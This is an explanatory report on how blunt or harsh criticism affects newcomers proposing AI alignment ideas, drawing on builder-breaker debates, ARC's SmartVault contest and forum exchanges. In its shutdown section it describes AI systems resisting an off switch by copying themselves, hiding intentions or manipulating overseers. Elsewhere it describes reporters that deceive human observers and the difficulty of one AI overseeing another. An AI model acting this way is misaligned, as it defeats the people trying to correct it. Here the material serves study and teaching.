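# Effects of harsh critique on newcomers who propose AI alignment ideas

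## Newcomers, their proposals and what counts as harsh critique

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people in charge of them want. Much of the discussion happens on public websites where outsiders can submit ideas, and newcomers often arrive with a proposed solution. Experienced researchers often reply quickly that the idea is old and doesn't work. Defenders of these quick replies think they keep newcomers from spending years on a dead end and save everyone else time. Critics think they teach newcomers to stop proposing ideas. Most of the direct evidence is firsthand testimony, and the two camps don't always mean the same thing by "harsh" or look for the same harms.

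Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before working as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Filan, 2021). In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it "is trying to do" what the operator wants, and he compares it to a human assistant. To extend his comparison, an assistant who books the wrong flight through a misunderstanding is still aligned with the employer, but one who books the right flight to get hold of the company credit card isn't.

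An alignment proposal is a suggested way to make an advanced AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. It might be a training method, a rule, a piece of system design or a policy for companies. First proposals tend to be large in scope. *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, lists the usual forms: one design concept, one utility function (a formula that scores outcomes for the system to maximise), one guideline for everybody, or "a large diagram full of boxes with lines to other boxes." *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer's post from 2023, fits this description. It suggested life itself as a starting point for alignment until somebody found a better definition, and asked readers for criticism and "fail scenarios." The writer says that trouble with publishing the post ended in a banned account, though this is only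 one side of the story.

In this report, a newcomer is anyone in their first year or two of alignment work, or an outsider offering a first idea. Newcomers may already be well respected in another field. One commenter on the Arbital article thought the article might suit a random forum user but not a machine learning researcher new to the topic.

### Why critics look for the case that fails

Alignment researchers often judge a proposal by looking for a single situation in which it goes wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. Most people call it builder-breaker.

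The running example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, then picks an action whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. So the builder wants to train an add-on, the "reporter," that answers questions about what the prediction model has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

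The builder first suggests that developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope it still answers correctly in hard ones. The breaker supposes that the prediction model represents the world very differently from the way people do. The builder replies that the reporter should then translate the model's picture into human terms. The breaker describes another reporter that training might produce, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give identical answers on the easy cases, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. When a theft is too clever for any human to notice, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

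At this point the builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If that doesn't work, the builder revises the proposal. In the next round, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the human observers, and then supplies the correct answers, knowing what really happened. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could devise but misses tricks that no human could understand. After two failures, the builder knows much more about what a third version has to do.

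The breaker never has to show that the bad outcome is likely. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a method which works for AI at human level may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. Christiano also gives a practical reason in *My research methodology* (2021), which is that thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher with pen and paper can get through many ideas quickly.

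Nearly everything fails a standard like that, including the experts' own work. In the same essay, Christiano tells failure stories about three families of methods, one of which, iterated amplification, is the approach he is best known for. His story against the third method, imitative generalization, required an AI system to run a detailed physical simulation of a world containing the computer it was running on. He noticed that this was impossible, repaired the story, and decided that the underlying problem remained. Still, he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, so his criticism didn't come from thinking the job was hopeless. A newcomer who hears "this fails" has been held to a standard that the critic's own ideas haven't met either, and the critic may forget to mention that.

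People disagree about how much a counterexample should count. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, treats the game as cooperative, with two sides that share a goal and guard against opposite errors, accepting a bad plan and discarding a good one. On that view, a useful critique targets a proposal's central idea and so rules out many similar proposals, while an objection to a technical detail is good news because it means the critic found the general plan plausible. A commenter replied that the method pushes researchers to abandon promising approaches because of speculative dangers. If ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) might fail in some way, the commenter would rather ask which training conditions would cause the failure, and then run experiments. The essayist answered that a builder can make that argument, but allowed that people may be treating counterexamples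 as decisive when they aren't. That seems to be the problem for newcomers, who may not feel able to answer a well-known researcher even though the rules let the builder respond.

### Where newcomers bring their ideas

The most accessible venue is probably LessWrong, an online forum devoted to improving human reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and AI has become one of its main subjects. According to the LessWrong guide for new users, moderators read every first post and first comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. The guide also points people with half-formed ideas to open threads, where the standard is much lower and a newcomer can ask whether anyone has already covered the idea.

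The Alignment Forum, a linked site for specialists, opened in 2018 and is run by the LessWrong team on the same software and database. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, said the designers wanted newcomers to be able to take part and learn while established researchers kept room for high-level discussion. But only about 50 to 100 members could post without review in 2021, according to the FAQ that accompanies the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The FAQ directed newcomers to LessWrong for feedback, and members or administrators could then promote the best posts to the Forum.

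Training programs offer a more sheltered setting. MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, by its own count, with more than 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants join a "stream," which MATS's *Summer 2026* describes as a group of scholars and mentors with a shared research agenda. They hear criticism from a mentor who chose to work with them after an application process that can include written answers, tests and interviews.

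Newcomers also take ideas directly to researchers, by email or in conversation, and organisations occasionally invite them to. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran an open contest on the SmartVault problem and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The rules, in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, allowed prizes for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Outside such events, a newcomer who contacts a researcher uninvited may get no answer. Arbital attributes this to fatigue, saying that everyone in the field has already heard "a dozen terrible Total Solutions" and that few people will make time for a stranger who shows no awareness of the usual obstacles.

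### Five features of a reply

Arguments about harshness often fail to distinguish the verdict, the tone, the timing, the reasons and the audience. An invented proposal helps to separate them. Suppose a software engineer new to the field suggests that an AI system should describe each plan in plain language to a panel of people, and go ahead only if the panel approves. A researcher sees a failure mode, meaning a specific way the proposal would go wrong. If training rewards approval, it rewards whatever descriptions win approval, accurate or not. A plain reply would be, "I don't think this works, because you'd be training the system to persuade the panel."

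If only the verdict changes, the reply becomes, "This won't hold for a system that can mislead the panel, but it could catch mistakes in weaker ones." The tone is the same, but the engineer now has something to work on. Readers also misread verdicts. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of "wireheading," in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. Someone new to the literature could easily conclude that researchers are confident this will happen, when their point is that reward signals can't rule it out. A two-line comment rarely makes clear whether the critic means "this will fail" or the much weaker "nobody has excluded this failure."

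The same verdict could be delivered in a harsher tone, as in "Anyone who'd done the reading would know you're training it to persuade the panel." The technical content is the same, but the reply now also passes judgment on the engineer. Tone can also be a problem when the verdict is favourable, as in "This one actually works, which I didn't expect from you." In the comments under the Arbital article, people treated tone and content separately. One commenter complained that the page risked sounding condescending, and separately disagreed with its main advice that newcomers should pick a single subproblem. The person who replied thought the complaint about condescension had merit and removed some of the language, but still asked what else anyone should do about people who claim to solve alignment in 15 seconds.

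The effect of a rejection depends on when it comes. If the engineer hears "I don't think this works" an hour after sketching the idea, they lose an afternoon's work. After six months, the same words apply to a finished paper and perhaps a job application. Early rejection has a drawback too, since the engineer may not yet have written down the part that would have answered the objection, perhaps a plan for the panel to check the descriptions against logs of what the system did. LessWrong's moderators review first posts before other readers see them, so their decision comes earlier than any public reply could.

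Without the reasons, the reply is "No, this is a known bad idea," which the engineer can't check, learn from or argue with. In a middle case, the critic points to an answer that exists somewhere else. Many critics keep a stock reply for a proposal they have met many times, and it counts as a reason only if the newcomer can see how it applies. One entrant in ARC's contest had sent in two rough "stub" proposals, and ARC told the entrant that it thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered them. The entrant couldn't see why that settled the matter, and posted both stubs in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* so that ARC could "clarify why these don't qualify."

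Finally, the researcher can send the reply in a private email or post it publicly with the engineer's name, where future employers may read it. A public reply can help others who have the same idea, but only the engineer bears the embarrassment. LessWrong takes a middle course when its moderators reject a submission. They put the text on a public page so that others can check their decisions, but leave out the author's username.

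Harsh critique is a reply that rejects an idea and is also curt, dismissive or demeaning. Blunt feedback is a negative verdict given early and without softening. For example, "I don't think this works, because you'd be training the system to persuade the panel," sent within the hour, is blunt but civil. Much of the disagreement arises because one person is defending that kind of reply while another is attacking a curt one that tells the newcomer to do the reading.

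### Four outcomes

Harsh critique might change how many ideas people produce, how good those ideas are, which newcomers stay (retention, the share still contributing after a stated time), and what the field loses or saves. Evidence about one of these effects doesn't settle another, and they can easily move in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical forum, 40 newcomers post 60 proposals in one month, and 3 of the proposals deserve further work. Replies then become harsher. A year later, 20 newcomers post 20 proposals in a month, and 2 of the proposals deserve further work.

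| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers posting | 40 | 20 |
| Proposals | 60 | 20 |
| Proposals worth pursuing | 3 | 2 |
| Share worth pursuing | 5% | 10% |

In the example, average quality doubled, but the number of good ideas fell by a third. The average would rise even if nobody became a better thinker, as long as people with weaker ideas were likelier to leave. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up that comes from who leaves rather than from anyone changing. Whether the field benefited depends on how good the missing idea was and what researchers did with the time they no longer spent on 40 proposals a month, neither of which the table shows.

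Figures from ARC's contest and from MATS each cover only part of what happens to newcomers. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 56, which shows how many proposals entrants produced and how good ARC judged them to be, but not how many entrants were still working on alignment a year later. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure measures retention, but not whether mentors' criticism led to better ideas or more of them. It also doesn't isolate mentoring's effect on retention, because MATS selects its participants, and those it admits may have been unusually likely to stay anyway.

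## The "why not just" replies to common proposals

When a newcomer's proposal is a familiar one, critics often reply with a link to an article or video. It usually opens with the newcomer's question, such as "why not just switch it off?" or "why not raise it like a child?", and then explains why the obvious solution fails. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns in the "Naive strategies" section of its textbook that no simple strategy has survived criticism so far. The section begins with Asimov's Laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The premise of these stock replies is also the title of an essay by alignment researcher John Wentworth, *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*.

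### Where to find them

Robert Miles makes videos about alignment for a general audience. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, he discusses the suggestion that companies are already a kind of superintelligence with the wrong goals, so people could manage artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way they manage companies. He gives the idea a lot of credit, agreeing that companies pursue goals and that a company of specialists can design a better rocket than any single engineer. But when he simulated groups that kept the best idea any member suggested, each extra member helped less than the one before. Companies also react slowly, which gives governments time to deal with them, while an AI system might react much faster. Miles spends 14 and a half minutes on whether companies are superintelligent, answers "kinda," and leaves the question of whether they are misaligned to another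 video.

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer website run by specialists and volunteers. AISafety.info's *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* lists eight questions that begin "Why can't we just," including telling the AI to be friendly, not building it a body, and using a more powerful AI to control a dangerous one. It also gives five common reasons that proposals fail:

- The proposal needs human observers who are smarter than the AI.
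- It makes sense in everyday language but is too unclear to use.
- It solves part of the problem and leaves the core untouched.
- It works only in situations that resemble the AI's training.
- It might work eventually, but probably not on the first try, and there may be only one try.

The page describes the eight ideas as "flawed, incomplete, or hard to implement." A newcomer would want to know which of these applies to each idea, since an incomplete idea may be worth finishing.

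Wentworth aims his "Why Not Just..." posts on LessWrong at working researchers as much as at beginners. In one, he asks why researchers can't build weak AI tools to help with alignment, and in the next, why they can't hand all the research to an AI.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also has such entries. Its list for Chapter 11 gives each question a one-line answer and a reading time of one to nine minutes. The answer to "Why not just read the AI's thoughts?" is "Their thoughts are hard to read." Someone who only skims the list sees a verdict with hardly any reasons, although the full entry is one click away.

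### Why not just turn it off?

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* answers in four paragraphs and four footnotes. It grants that an off switch might make an AI system safer, but warns that the system may resist its use. It compares the system to a parent who cares about their child and not at all about their own life. The parent would still resist an attacker, because a dead parent can't protect the child. Similarly, an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to stay on if shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal. A capable enough system could act on that reason by copying itself elsewhere or hiding its intentions.

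According to the page, the solution would be a "corrigible" system, roughly one that works with people's attempts to correct it. Researchers don't yet know how to build a goal-directed system like that, even in simple cases.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains part of the difficulty. Designers want the AI to pursue one goal until somebody presses the button, then switch to the goal of shutting down, and they want it to leave the button alone. Suppose the AI expects to score 100 points if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. It then gains by blocking the button. If the designers try to fix this by awarding 150 points for shutdown, the AI gains by pressing the button itself or frightening somebody into pressing it. An exact balance would remove both incentives, but the designers would have to maintain it in every situation the AI could encounter.

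The short reply therefore applies only to an AI that has goals, is capable enough to defeat the people at the switch, and isn't corrigible. AISafety.info acknowledges in a footnote that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that some modern language models arguably are too. So a newcomer who was thinking of today's chatbots may be right, but has to read the footnote to find out. AISafety.info claims that nobody knows how to make a dependable off switch for a powerful, goal-directed system, not that making one is impossible, and its wording is suitably cautious ("might be difficult").

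Other answers to the same question give different reasons. The supplement's entry *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies, which run their AI systems in data centres, don't like to turn off a source of revenue, and that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it had escaped. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* is mostly about human delay. It describes managers who kept hoping for a better weather forecast until it was too late to move a rocket out of a hurricane's path. It also notes that an OpenAI engineer who discovered that GPT-4 had "gone rogue" would have to shut down several services, not one machine. One danger described in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* is that the AI talks its overseers out of it. Anthony Aguirre's *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off* compares the task to turning off social media or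 the internet. *Can't we just unplug it?* says the difficulty depends on how fast a system gains power and how much people rely on it, and asks who "we" are.

These differences matter because a critic who links to the wrong page rebuts an idea the newcomer didn't propose. Suppose a newcomer suggests regular shutdown drills, with an outside inspector who has legal authority to order a real shutdown. That would address much of the concern in Second Thoughts but do little about an AI that resists. Another newcomer might have a method for making an AI indifferent to its off switch, which would answer the objection on AISafety.info but wouldn't help if the company refused to press the button.

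### Why not just outsource alignment research to an AI?

This suggestion is popular among professionals as well as newcomers. According to the supplement's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Anthropic now seems to treat a version of it as a central part of its alignment strategy. Wentworth's reply, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle.

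Wentworth thinks anyone who gives an AI a job they couldn't do themselves will usually be in the position of a client who doesn't know what to ask an expert for. He lists several schemes, from asking a language model for alignment research to training one model to propose ideas and another to find flaws in them while a person judges. The later schemes are meant to provide a better expert, but none of them helps the client know what to ask for.

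Wentworth's example starts with somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. The model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer, even though it was never a forecast of what the plan would do. Wentworth guesses that at least 30 percent of the people who hope to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real ones to be subtler. The example fits a model that has only learned to continue text, like the GPT-3 he mentions, better than one further trained to answer questions, but his general point about the client doesn't depend on the example.

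The client's ignorance also makes it hard to choose an expert. Wentworth cites the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who wrote that a company without good taste can't just hire a good designer, because it can't recognise one. Similarly, a person who rewards an AI's answers during training can't reliably reward the expert ones without knowing which they are. Trial and error doesn't help a client who can't see that anything went wrong.

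He considers two remedies. A better interface could prevent some mistakes, as when aircraft designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever so that pilots would stop confusing it with the identical lever beside it. But an interface designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, which again takes expertise in alignment. He prefers that the client learn more. Even partial knowledge helps, so he advises people who hope to outsource alignment to study its hardest parts themselves.

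The strongest objections appear in the comments below the post. Jonathan Paulson wrote that the argument "proves way too much," since most office work consists of tasks that one person hands to another, and checking work is often easier than doing it. Wentworth replied that in such cases the client usually could have done the job, the product is standard, such as a simple will, or the task's real purpose is to keep up appearances. He also clarified that "problems are the default, not that they're guaranteed," and that he expected mild failures more often than total ones. Paulson answered that companies make phones and aeroplanes even though no chief executive could design a whole one. Wentworth guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any single piece of the iPhone's design, but this is hard to check and doesn't cover Boeing. On Boeing, he could say only that the planes were probably far from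 optimal.

Simon Fischer said the argument would even prove P=NP, the unproven claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He pointed out that people who can't program buy software and click around to see if it works. Wentworth countered that his uncle, who was in the septic business, had paid for a customer-tracking app and got a mess. Fischer answered that nobody needs to know how to code to see that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't pick out a competent developer or afford to keep trying new ones. By the end, Wentworth said he was still fairly confident that the phenomenon was real, but less confident that he had explained it properly.

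A commenter called DirectedEvolution suggested that outsourcing works when success is easy to recognise. Without understanding rockets, for example, John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to whoever landed Americans on the moon. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment has no such easily recognised goal yet. As a small test, DirectedEvolution pasted about eight paragraphs of the SmartVault problem into ChatGPT, which suggested solutions and then ways to defeat them. DirectedEvolution said none of it was new, and another reader thought the exercise proved Wentworth's point.

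Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who shares Wentworth's preference for human research, found the logic odd, because if people can't recognise a good solution from an AI, they presumably can't recognise their own either, and both plans fail. Wentworth said the difference was that people who want to outsource the problem have usually avoided thinking hard about it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, didn't accept that description of himself. He thought people should do alignment research now, partly so that they could automate it later, and called the post "far from a knockdown." Wentworth replied that Karnofsky was a good role model.

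In a later review, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the post "insufficiently charitable." She thought its warnings were relevant but that it didn't address its opponents' main hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. She thought people who were cautious enough might get some value from an AI's proposals, but that they would also need strong safeguards against deception, and that nobody knows how to build those safeguards.

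After these exchanges, Wentworth claims that people who don't understand alignment will probably fail to get it from an AI and may not notice the failure. This claim is about robustness and hardly applies to a researcher like Karnofsky, who is studying the problem and wants help. The supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, goes further and argues that researchers, too, are extremely unlikely to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to deceive them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book, proposes that developers first build AI agents as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people alive, and only then ask them to solve the remaining problems. A critic of this proposal would need to show why the first step fails.

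### Godzilla and the missing reasons

Wentworth makes his harshest version of the argument in an earlier essay, where he compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. A "clever researcher" in the essay explains how a scheme handles several known problems, and the reply is a joke in capital letters about Tokyo property values. The researcher offers a better implementation, gets the same joke, and eventually complains that nobody is taking the plan seriously or saying how it would fail.

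The essay then gives reasons. Wentworth thinks such plans are brittle because people bring in the second AI to catch problems they can't see, so they can't recover when it misses one. He also worries that a list of known failures misleads researchers into believing a plan is safe once they have fixed everything on the list. That is a fair warning about builder-breaker, but it puts the person with the proposal in a difficult position, because a builder can repair a plan to meet a specific counterexample, whereas no repair is allowed to answer this objection.

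Several commenters attacked the comparison itself. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of storage products, which use software to detect and repair hardware errors. Wentworth replied that engineers have an excellent theory of error correction, and that he'd be far more hopeful about AI oversight if alignment had anything as solid. Another commenter feared that the label would make people ignore tools with limited but real uses, such as debate between AI systems. Wentworth eventually wrote that oversight by a second AI could be part of a workable plan if something else had already solved the hard parts, a qualification missing from the joke.

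### How the formats compare

| Example | Length | Tone | Reasons given | What the reader can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video on corporations | Over 14 minutes | Chatty and curious | Definitions, examples, a small simulation | Watch the next video |
| Question page on the off switch | Four paragraphs | Patient | One analogy, with limits in footnotes | Follow the further reading |
| Forum post on outsourcing | 11 minutes to read | Comic and rather impatient | A mechanism, worked examples, partial remedies | Study alignment, or argue in the comments |
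| Book supplement, Chapter 11 | 1 to 9 minutes an entry | Certain, sometimes sarcastic | Company behaviour and expected AI behaviour | Submit a question |

Longer replies aren't always gentler. AISafety.info's answers are brief and never mock the person asking, while the supplement is longer and sometimes sarcastic. For example, *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* mockingly congratulates executives who built AI only to study it ("You did it! You succeeded."). It targets companies and their leaders, but a newcomer with the same idea could easily feel mocked too.

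None of the four asks the reader to submit a repaired proposal. The forum post comes closest, because readers can respond in the comments and Wentworth often answered. Otherwise, newcomers can learn why their idea failed but don't get another turn as the builder to revise it.

A stock reply still has advantages over most individual ones. Sending it takes a few seconds, so even a critic tired of the question may be willing to do so. Everyone who asks gets the same reasons, whatever the critic's mood. It is also impersonal. AISafety.info published its off-switch page without any particular newcomer in mind, so the page can't be a judgment on that person's ability, although a critic can add a rude comment when sending the link.

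### When the reply answers a different idea

A critic who matches a proposal to the nearest familiar one can miss part of what the proposer is asking. In *Analogy of AI alignment as raising a child*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the asker compared AI developers to religious parents who insist on their children's values, and wondered if it was wrong to write the goals of another sentient being. The asker had already noted that children don't become superintelligent. The answer linked to a five-minute Miles video and suggested that the real task is to build a system that won't destroy the world when somebody tries to raise it like a child. The asker had requested links, so the video was a reasonable reply, but the answer addressed only whether an upbringing would work and not the moral question.

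The label "raise it like a child" covers several different ideas. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* puts the AI in the parent's role, so that it would care about people and their independence. Its writer already doubts that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of care, so a reply explaining that training might not instil the right values would add little. *Nurturing instead of control* comes with a code repository and asks readers which parts are most likely to fail and how to stress-test its method for resolving conflicts. The stock reply might help with the first question but not the second, because whoever wrote it had never seen the method. Either project may still be bad, but a critic would have to read it to find out.

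Byrnes is more careful in *Two paths forward*. He considers it a mistake to think that a safe AGI needs only a loving human family. But he also says that "life experience," his term for training data, matters particularly for an AGI with humanlike social instincts, and he investigates how the brain might produce those instincts. A newcomer who read only that the idea was mistaken would not learn that Byrnes accepts part of it.

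Sometimes the mismatch is in dispute. In a comment on the outsourcing post, Tor Økland Barstad objected to the claim that none of the existing schemes addressed the client's ignorance, because he believed his own did. In his scheme, AI systems would break their arguments into small steps that people could judge separately. Other AI systems would then try to use the same scoring rules to support opposite conclusions, and if they succeeded, people would know not to trust the rules. Barstad had approached Wentworth about the scheme before and said he understood that Wentworth hadn't had time, but he warned him about "painting with too broad a brush."

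Wentworth skimmed the proposal and didn't see how it solved the problem. He added that he had covered its main faults in a separate post about dividing problems into parts. When Barstad sent a shorter summary, Wentworth gave specific objections, including that rules that never support contradictory conclusions can still reward false ones. Barstad agreed that consistency wasn't enough and wrote several long explanations of what else he would require. In one, he said he probably wouldn't be in touch for a while if Wentworth didn't respond.

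## The case for fast and blunt feedback

People who defend quick rejection mostly worry about wasted years. John Wentworth makes this argument in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He guesses that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning open with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI," and that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. Wentworth warns at the top of the essay that these are tentative personal impressions, and he says the five-year estimate rests on "very limited data."

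In Wentworth's experience, people from other backgrounds start with other ideas. People who don't know the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they come up until none are left. People who like theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want by watching what they do. Wentworth himself started with a cooperative version of this method, which he sketched in notes from about 2016 and 2017.

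Wentworth spent about five years on neighbouring problems before he turned to alignment. He thinks this took three or four years off his path, but he doesn't recommend it to newcomers for that reason alone. If he is right, an early "this won't work, and here's why" is well worth hearing, because an hour of criticism takes far less time than those five years. He believes people progress fastest when they look for problems in their own plans and argue with people who see the subject very differently, and slowest when they bury themselves in the technical details of one approach. None of this requires rudeness, so he is defending blunt feedback rather than harsh critique.

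His evidence that anyone can shorten the path comes from about a dozen people he trained through MATS that summer. He judged that the median participant had gained about three years, because their project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. But he was their mentor, and he made the comparison before anyone could see what they went on to do.

Nicholas Kross, a reader, gave some support in the comments. Someone at a conference had taken Kross through the objections Wentworth would probably raise. That conversation and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky helped turn Kross away from "my bad ideas" and towards studying the main problems more deeply. Defenders of blunt feedback hope for this outcome, but a newcomer who gave up after hearing the same objections would be less likely to be reading the thread.

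### Correlated bets

Wentworth wrote the essay in reply to people who ask why funders don't back nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. They argue, by analogy with venture capital, that a funder should place many unrelated bets because a few projects produce most of the value and nobody can reliably pick them in advance. Wentworth objects that newcomers' bets are closely related.

Suppose a hypothetical funder backs 100 newcomers, and each distinct idea has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others. If all 100 ideas are different, the chance that at least one works is about 87 percent. If 75 of the newcomers share one idea and the other 25 each have a different one, the chance drops to about 41 percent, the same as if the funder had backed only 26 people with different ideas.

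The SmartVault contest is the best outside check on whether newcomers' ideas are correlated, as Wentworth would expect. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it thought there was "a large space of possible training strategies" and that it had explored only a small fraction of them. After reading the entries, ARC reported that most covered approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. About 90 percent fit under 16 headings, one of which was training AI assistants. The entrants had all read the same long description of the problem, which included sample strategies, so their ideas were probably more alike than those of newcomers choosing their own subject would be. The entries were still worth reading. ARC said that their quality had surprised it, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen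 before.

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed with Wentworth about the ideas themselves. He didn't think training AI to help with alignment was a bad idea. He would tell newcomers that they had named "entire research topics unto themselves" and that nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. His comment was one of the two highest-scoring replies to the essay, both of which were objections. If Hubinger is right, the 75 people in the example haven't all made the same bet. One might learn to interpret a model's internals while another trains a model to find flaws in plans, and the first could succeed even if the second fails.

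Wentworth didn't reply to Hubinger in the thread. The essay gives no reasons for calling the ideas bad, and when Chris Leong asked for some, another reader pointed to Wentworth's "Why Not Just..." posts. The closest thing to an answer is probably his 2023 post on outsourcing, where he argues that such schemes share a flaw, in that the client doesn't know what to ask for. A shared flaw would keep the bets correlated even if the methods looked different. Kross had taken the criticism well and ended up agreeing with Hubinger's description, saying that "my research ideas were actually research topics." A critic can tell a newcomer that their idea is really a research topic as quickly as they can call it bad, and doing so gives the newcomer somewhere to start.

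There was also some disagreement about funding. A commenter, Yitz, argued that slow progress is hardly a reason to withhold money, because people who can work full-time should learn faster. Wentworth replied that he wanted funders to pay newcomers to get through the early stage, rather than pay for a first project and hope they matured along the way. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, said that nearly anyone promising could already get a few months' funding to learn, but that someone interested only in one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need "a really great argument."

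### How far one failure generalises

The other high-scoring objection came from a reader called moridinamael, who worried that critics reject ideas that aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only ideas that are guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, the field could end up with many underdeveloped proposals that people abandoned as soon as somebody found a possible failure mode.

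Wentworth accepted that this was a problem in principle, but said that people confuse a guarantee with robustness. A robust plan keeps working when something unexpected happens. He argued that since nobody can foresee everything about a new kind of AI, a plan that fails at the first surprise will certainly fail in practice. A critic who says "your strategy fails in case X" is therefore giving X as one example of a broad class of failures. He thinks newcomers often make the mistake of answering that X is unlikely, without asking what else would go wrong for the same reason.

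In the engineer's proposal from earlier, a panel approves plans that an AI describes in plain language. The critic says the AI might hide a security hole in a software update. The engineer replies that this is far-fetched, and adds a security expert to the panel. But the security hole was only one example of something the AI understands and the panel doesn't, and there could be many others. If 20 independent surprises could each defeat the plan, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 64 percent. Removing the one the critic named lowers it to about 62 percent.

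In ARC's contest, for example, some entrants wanted to detect a bad reporter, one that only predicts what people will believe, by checking whether its workings would help another model predict human behaviour. ARC replied that training might produce a bad reporter whose workings were so scrambled that no other model could reuse them. Two other proposals tried to penalise any reporter that developers could easily adapt to many different prediction models. The same counterexample defeated them, because a scrambled reporter would also be hard to adapt. One counterexample had therefore ruled out several ideas, including some that its inventors hadn't been thinking about.

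Sorting proposals this way can also go wrong. One entrant complained in a comment under the results that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. The person replying for ARC admitted misremembering the proposal and possibly misunderstanding it, explained how ARC had read it, and offered feedback on a more precise version, which the entrant then wrote. The dispute may not have changed the verdict, but a newcomer told only the name of a category couldn't have raised this objection.

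The researcher Quintin Pope raised a different problem, that people reason badly without experiments. He thought the alignment community dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly, and often for the wrong reasons. For example, he thought rewarding an AI for making people smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he had never seen a clear explanation of the mechanism that made failure certain. Wentworth had already argued that people often have plenty of evidence from similar cases and mistake the lack of a formal experiment for a lack of knowledge. He now added that nobody in such a young field can prove that an idea will or won't work. He thought the sensible response to an unlikely idea was to drop it, though one or two people might pursue it so that the field didn't rely entirely on the same approach.

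Here he says only that the idea looks unlikely to work, whereas he told moridinamael that a plan without robustness was guaranteed to fail. The weaker claim may be a good enough reason for a funder to spend money elsewhere.

### When everyone gets the same verdict

Defenders also argue that softened feedback misinforms people. A critic who tells every newcomer "interesting, keep going" may be trying to be kind, but the newcomers learn nothing about their ideas. *“Yes, and—” Requires the Possibility of “No, Because—”* (2025) applies some information theory to the problem, starting from Scott Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No*. The average amount of information in a yes-or-no answer is:

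−P(yes) × log P(yes) − P(no) × log P(no)

If a critic approves every proposal, the verdicts contain no information, because everyone knows them in advance. A yes-or-no verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the critic approves half of all proposals.

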